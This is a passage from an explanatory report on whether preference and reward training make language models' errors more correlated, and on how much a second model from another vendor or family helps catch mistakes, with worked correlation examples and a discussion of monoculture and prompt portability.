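| 8 billion, after RLVR | 0.83 | 63.5% |
| 70 billion, after SFT | 0.47 | 67.9% |
| 70 billion, after DPO | 0.75 | 78.1% |

DPO raised the correlation sharply at both sizes, while RLVR added little. In another pair of checkpoints, from Princeton researchers, DPO raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.64. The size of that increase means less because the Princeton SFT model was right only 54.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and a model close to guessing will have nearly uncorrelated errors.

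This is good evidence that DPO can make copies of one model fail together, but it says nothing about whether different developers' models become more alike. For copies of one model, the correlation depends only on how consistent the model is. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a copy gets question $i$ wrong, and $\bar p$ the average over all questions. If the copies answer independently, then

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

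Suppose a model is wrong a third of the time. If it has a one-in-three chance of error on every question, $p_i$ never varies and the correlation is 0, so a vote among many copies would nearly always be right. If it is always wrong on a third of the questions and always right on the rest, the correlation is 1 and adding copies doesn't improve the vote. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, and the correlation is calculated from that model alone. Begin and colleagues' result is another case of DPO making one model more repetitive.

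More repetitive answers can still be more accurate. At 70 billion parameters, DPO made extra copies less useful but raised the accuracy of a single copy by 10 percentage points, which matters more to someone who asks only once. Correlations may also be lower on subjects where misconceptions are less common than on those TruthfulQA covers.

Begin and colleagues measured correlations across families, using finished models of similar size from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM. The average correlation was 0.40 between families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. They didn't compare different families before and after DPO, so their results don't show whether preference training raised the correlation between families.

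Hossain and colleagues came closer to that test by training Qwen, Mistral and Phi models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. They ran each model with two prompts, and the average correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is some evidence that reward training doesn't have to make different developers' models share more mistakes. But the training was light and accuracy barely changed, so a leading developer's much longer training could have a different effect. The result doesn't contradict Begin and colleagues, because the method was different and most of the comparisons were between families.

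### How much a second vendor helps

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. The chance that both are wrong on the same question is $0.01+0.09\rho$:

| Second model | Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Another family | 0.40 | 4.6% | 54% |
| Another copy of the same model | 0.68 | 7.1% | 29% |

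Getting a second opinion from a model in another family nearly doubles the share of errors that the comparison can reveal, but almost half remain hidden. When the models disagree, someone still has to find out which is right.

The benefit of using different models varies with the task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. The correlation between two single answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models, so 30 different models would count as only about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than models from different families. A buyer who switches families to get independent estimates might gain nothing on such a task.

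Models of different ability can bring more variety than models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the leading models had less of an advantage and the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Variety helps only if the added models are accurate enough, so a company has to measure both variety and accuracy on its own task. A few hundred questions with trusted answers would give it a rough estimate of how often its two models fail together.

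*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes correlated decisions from technological monoculture, in which many organizations depend on one component that can break, as with recent failures at Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike. A backup model from another company protects against an outage, a price rise or a sudden retirement even if it makes the same mistakes, as long as the two models don't run on the same cloud service.

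### How poor portability can bring the risk back

A second vendor's model helps only if the product works on it. In the GRACE experiment, GPT-4.1 averaged 80% with prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 and 94% with prompts tuned for it. A company that built its product on DeepSeek and tried GPT-4.1 without new prompts would see the lower figure, and might reasonably decide that GPT-4.1 was not good enough and keep everything on DeepSeek.

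If many companies start with the same popular model and each makes that decision, they will all depend on it, even though several good alternatives exist. In Begin and colleagues' figures, this is the difference between a correlation of 0.40 and one of 0.68. This can happen even if no company prefers monoculture, because each saves the cost of tuning and testing a second set of prompts, while most of the harm from shared failures falls on others, such as applicants whom every employer rejects.

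This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that prompts keep companies with one vendor. The low rate of switching among open-source applications could have other explanations.

Better portability wouldn't necessarily prevent monoculture either. If every prompt worked equally well on every model, companies could easily spread their work over several vendors, but portability alone would give them no reason to, and they could all move to whichever model was most accurate that month. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, both firms freely choose the shared algorithm with no switching costs.

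A poorly tuned prompt for the backup model can also make the two models' errors look less correlated than they would be with a good prompt. Suppose the main model is wrong on 10% of questions, and the backup, when well prompted, is wrong on the same 10%. With a prompt written for the main model, the backup also fails on a different 10% because it misreads the required format. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.67, but the backup still avoids none of the main model's errors. A company should tune the backup's prompt before measuring the correlation, and count how many of the main model's errors the backup avoids.

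Tuning may also have a drawback, because more detailed prompts made different models' answers more alike in experiments by Chlenski and colleagues. Some of this similarity probably arises because the added detail makes the task clearer, which is desirable. But a detailed prompt can also contain a mistake, such as an outdated refund rule, and every model that follows it will give the same wrong answer. Companies that use one core prompt for all their models need to check its facts against a source other than those models.
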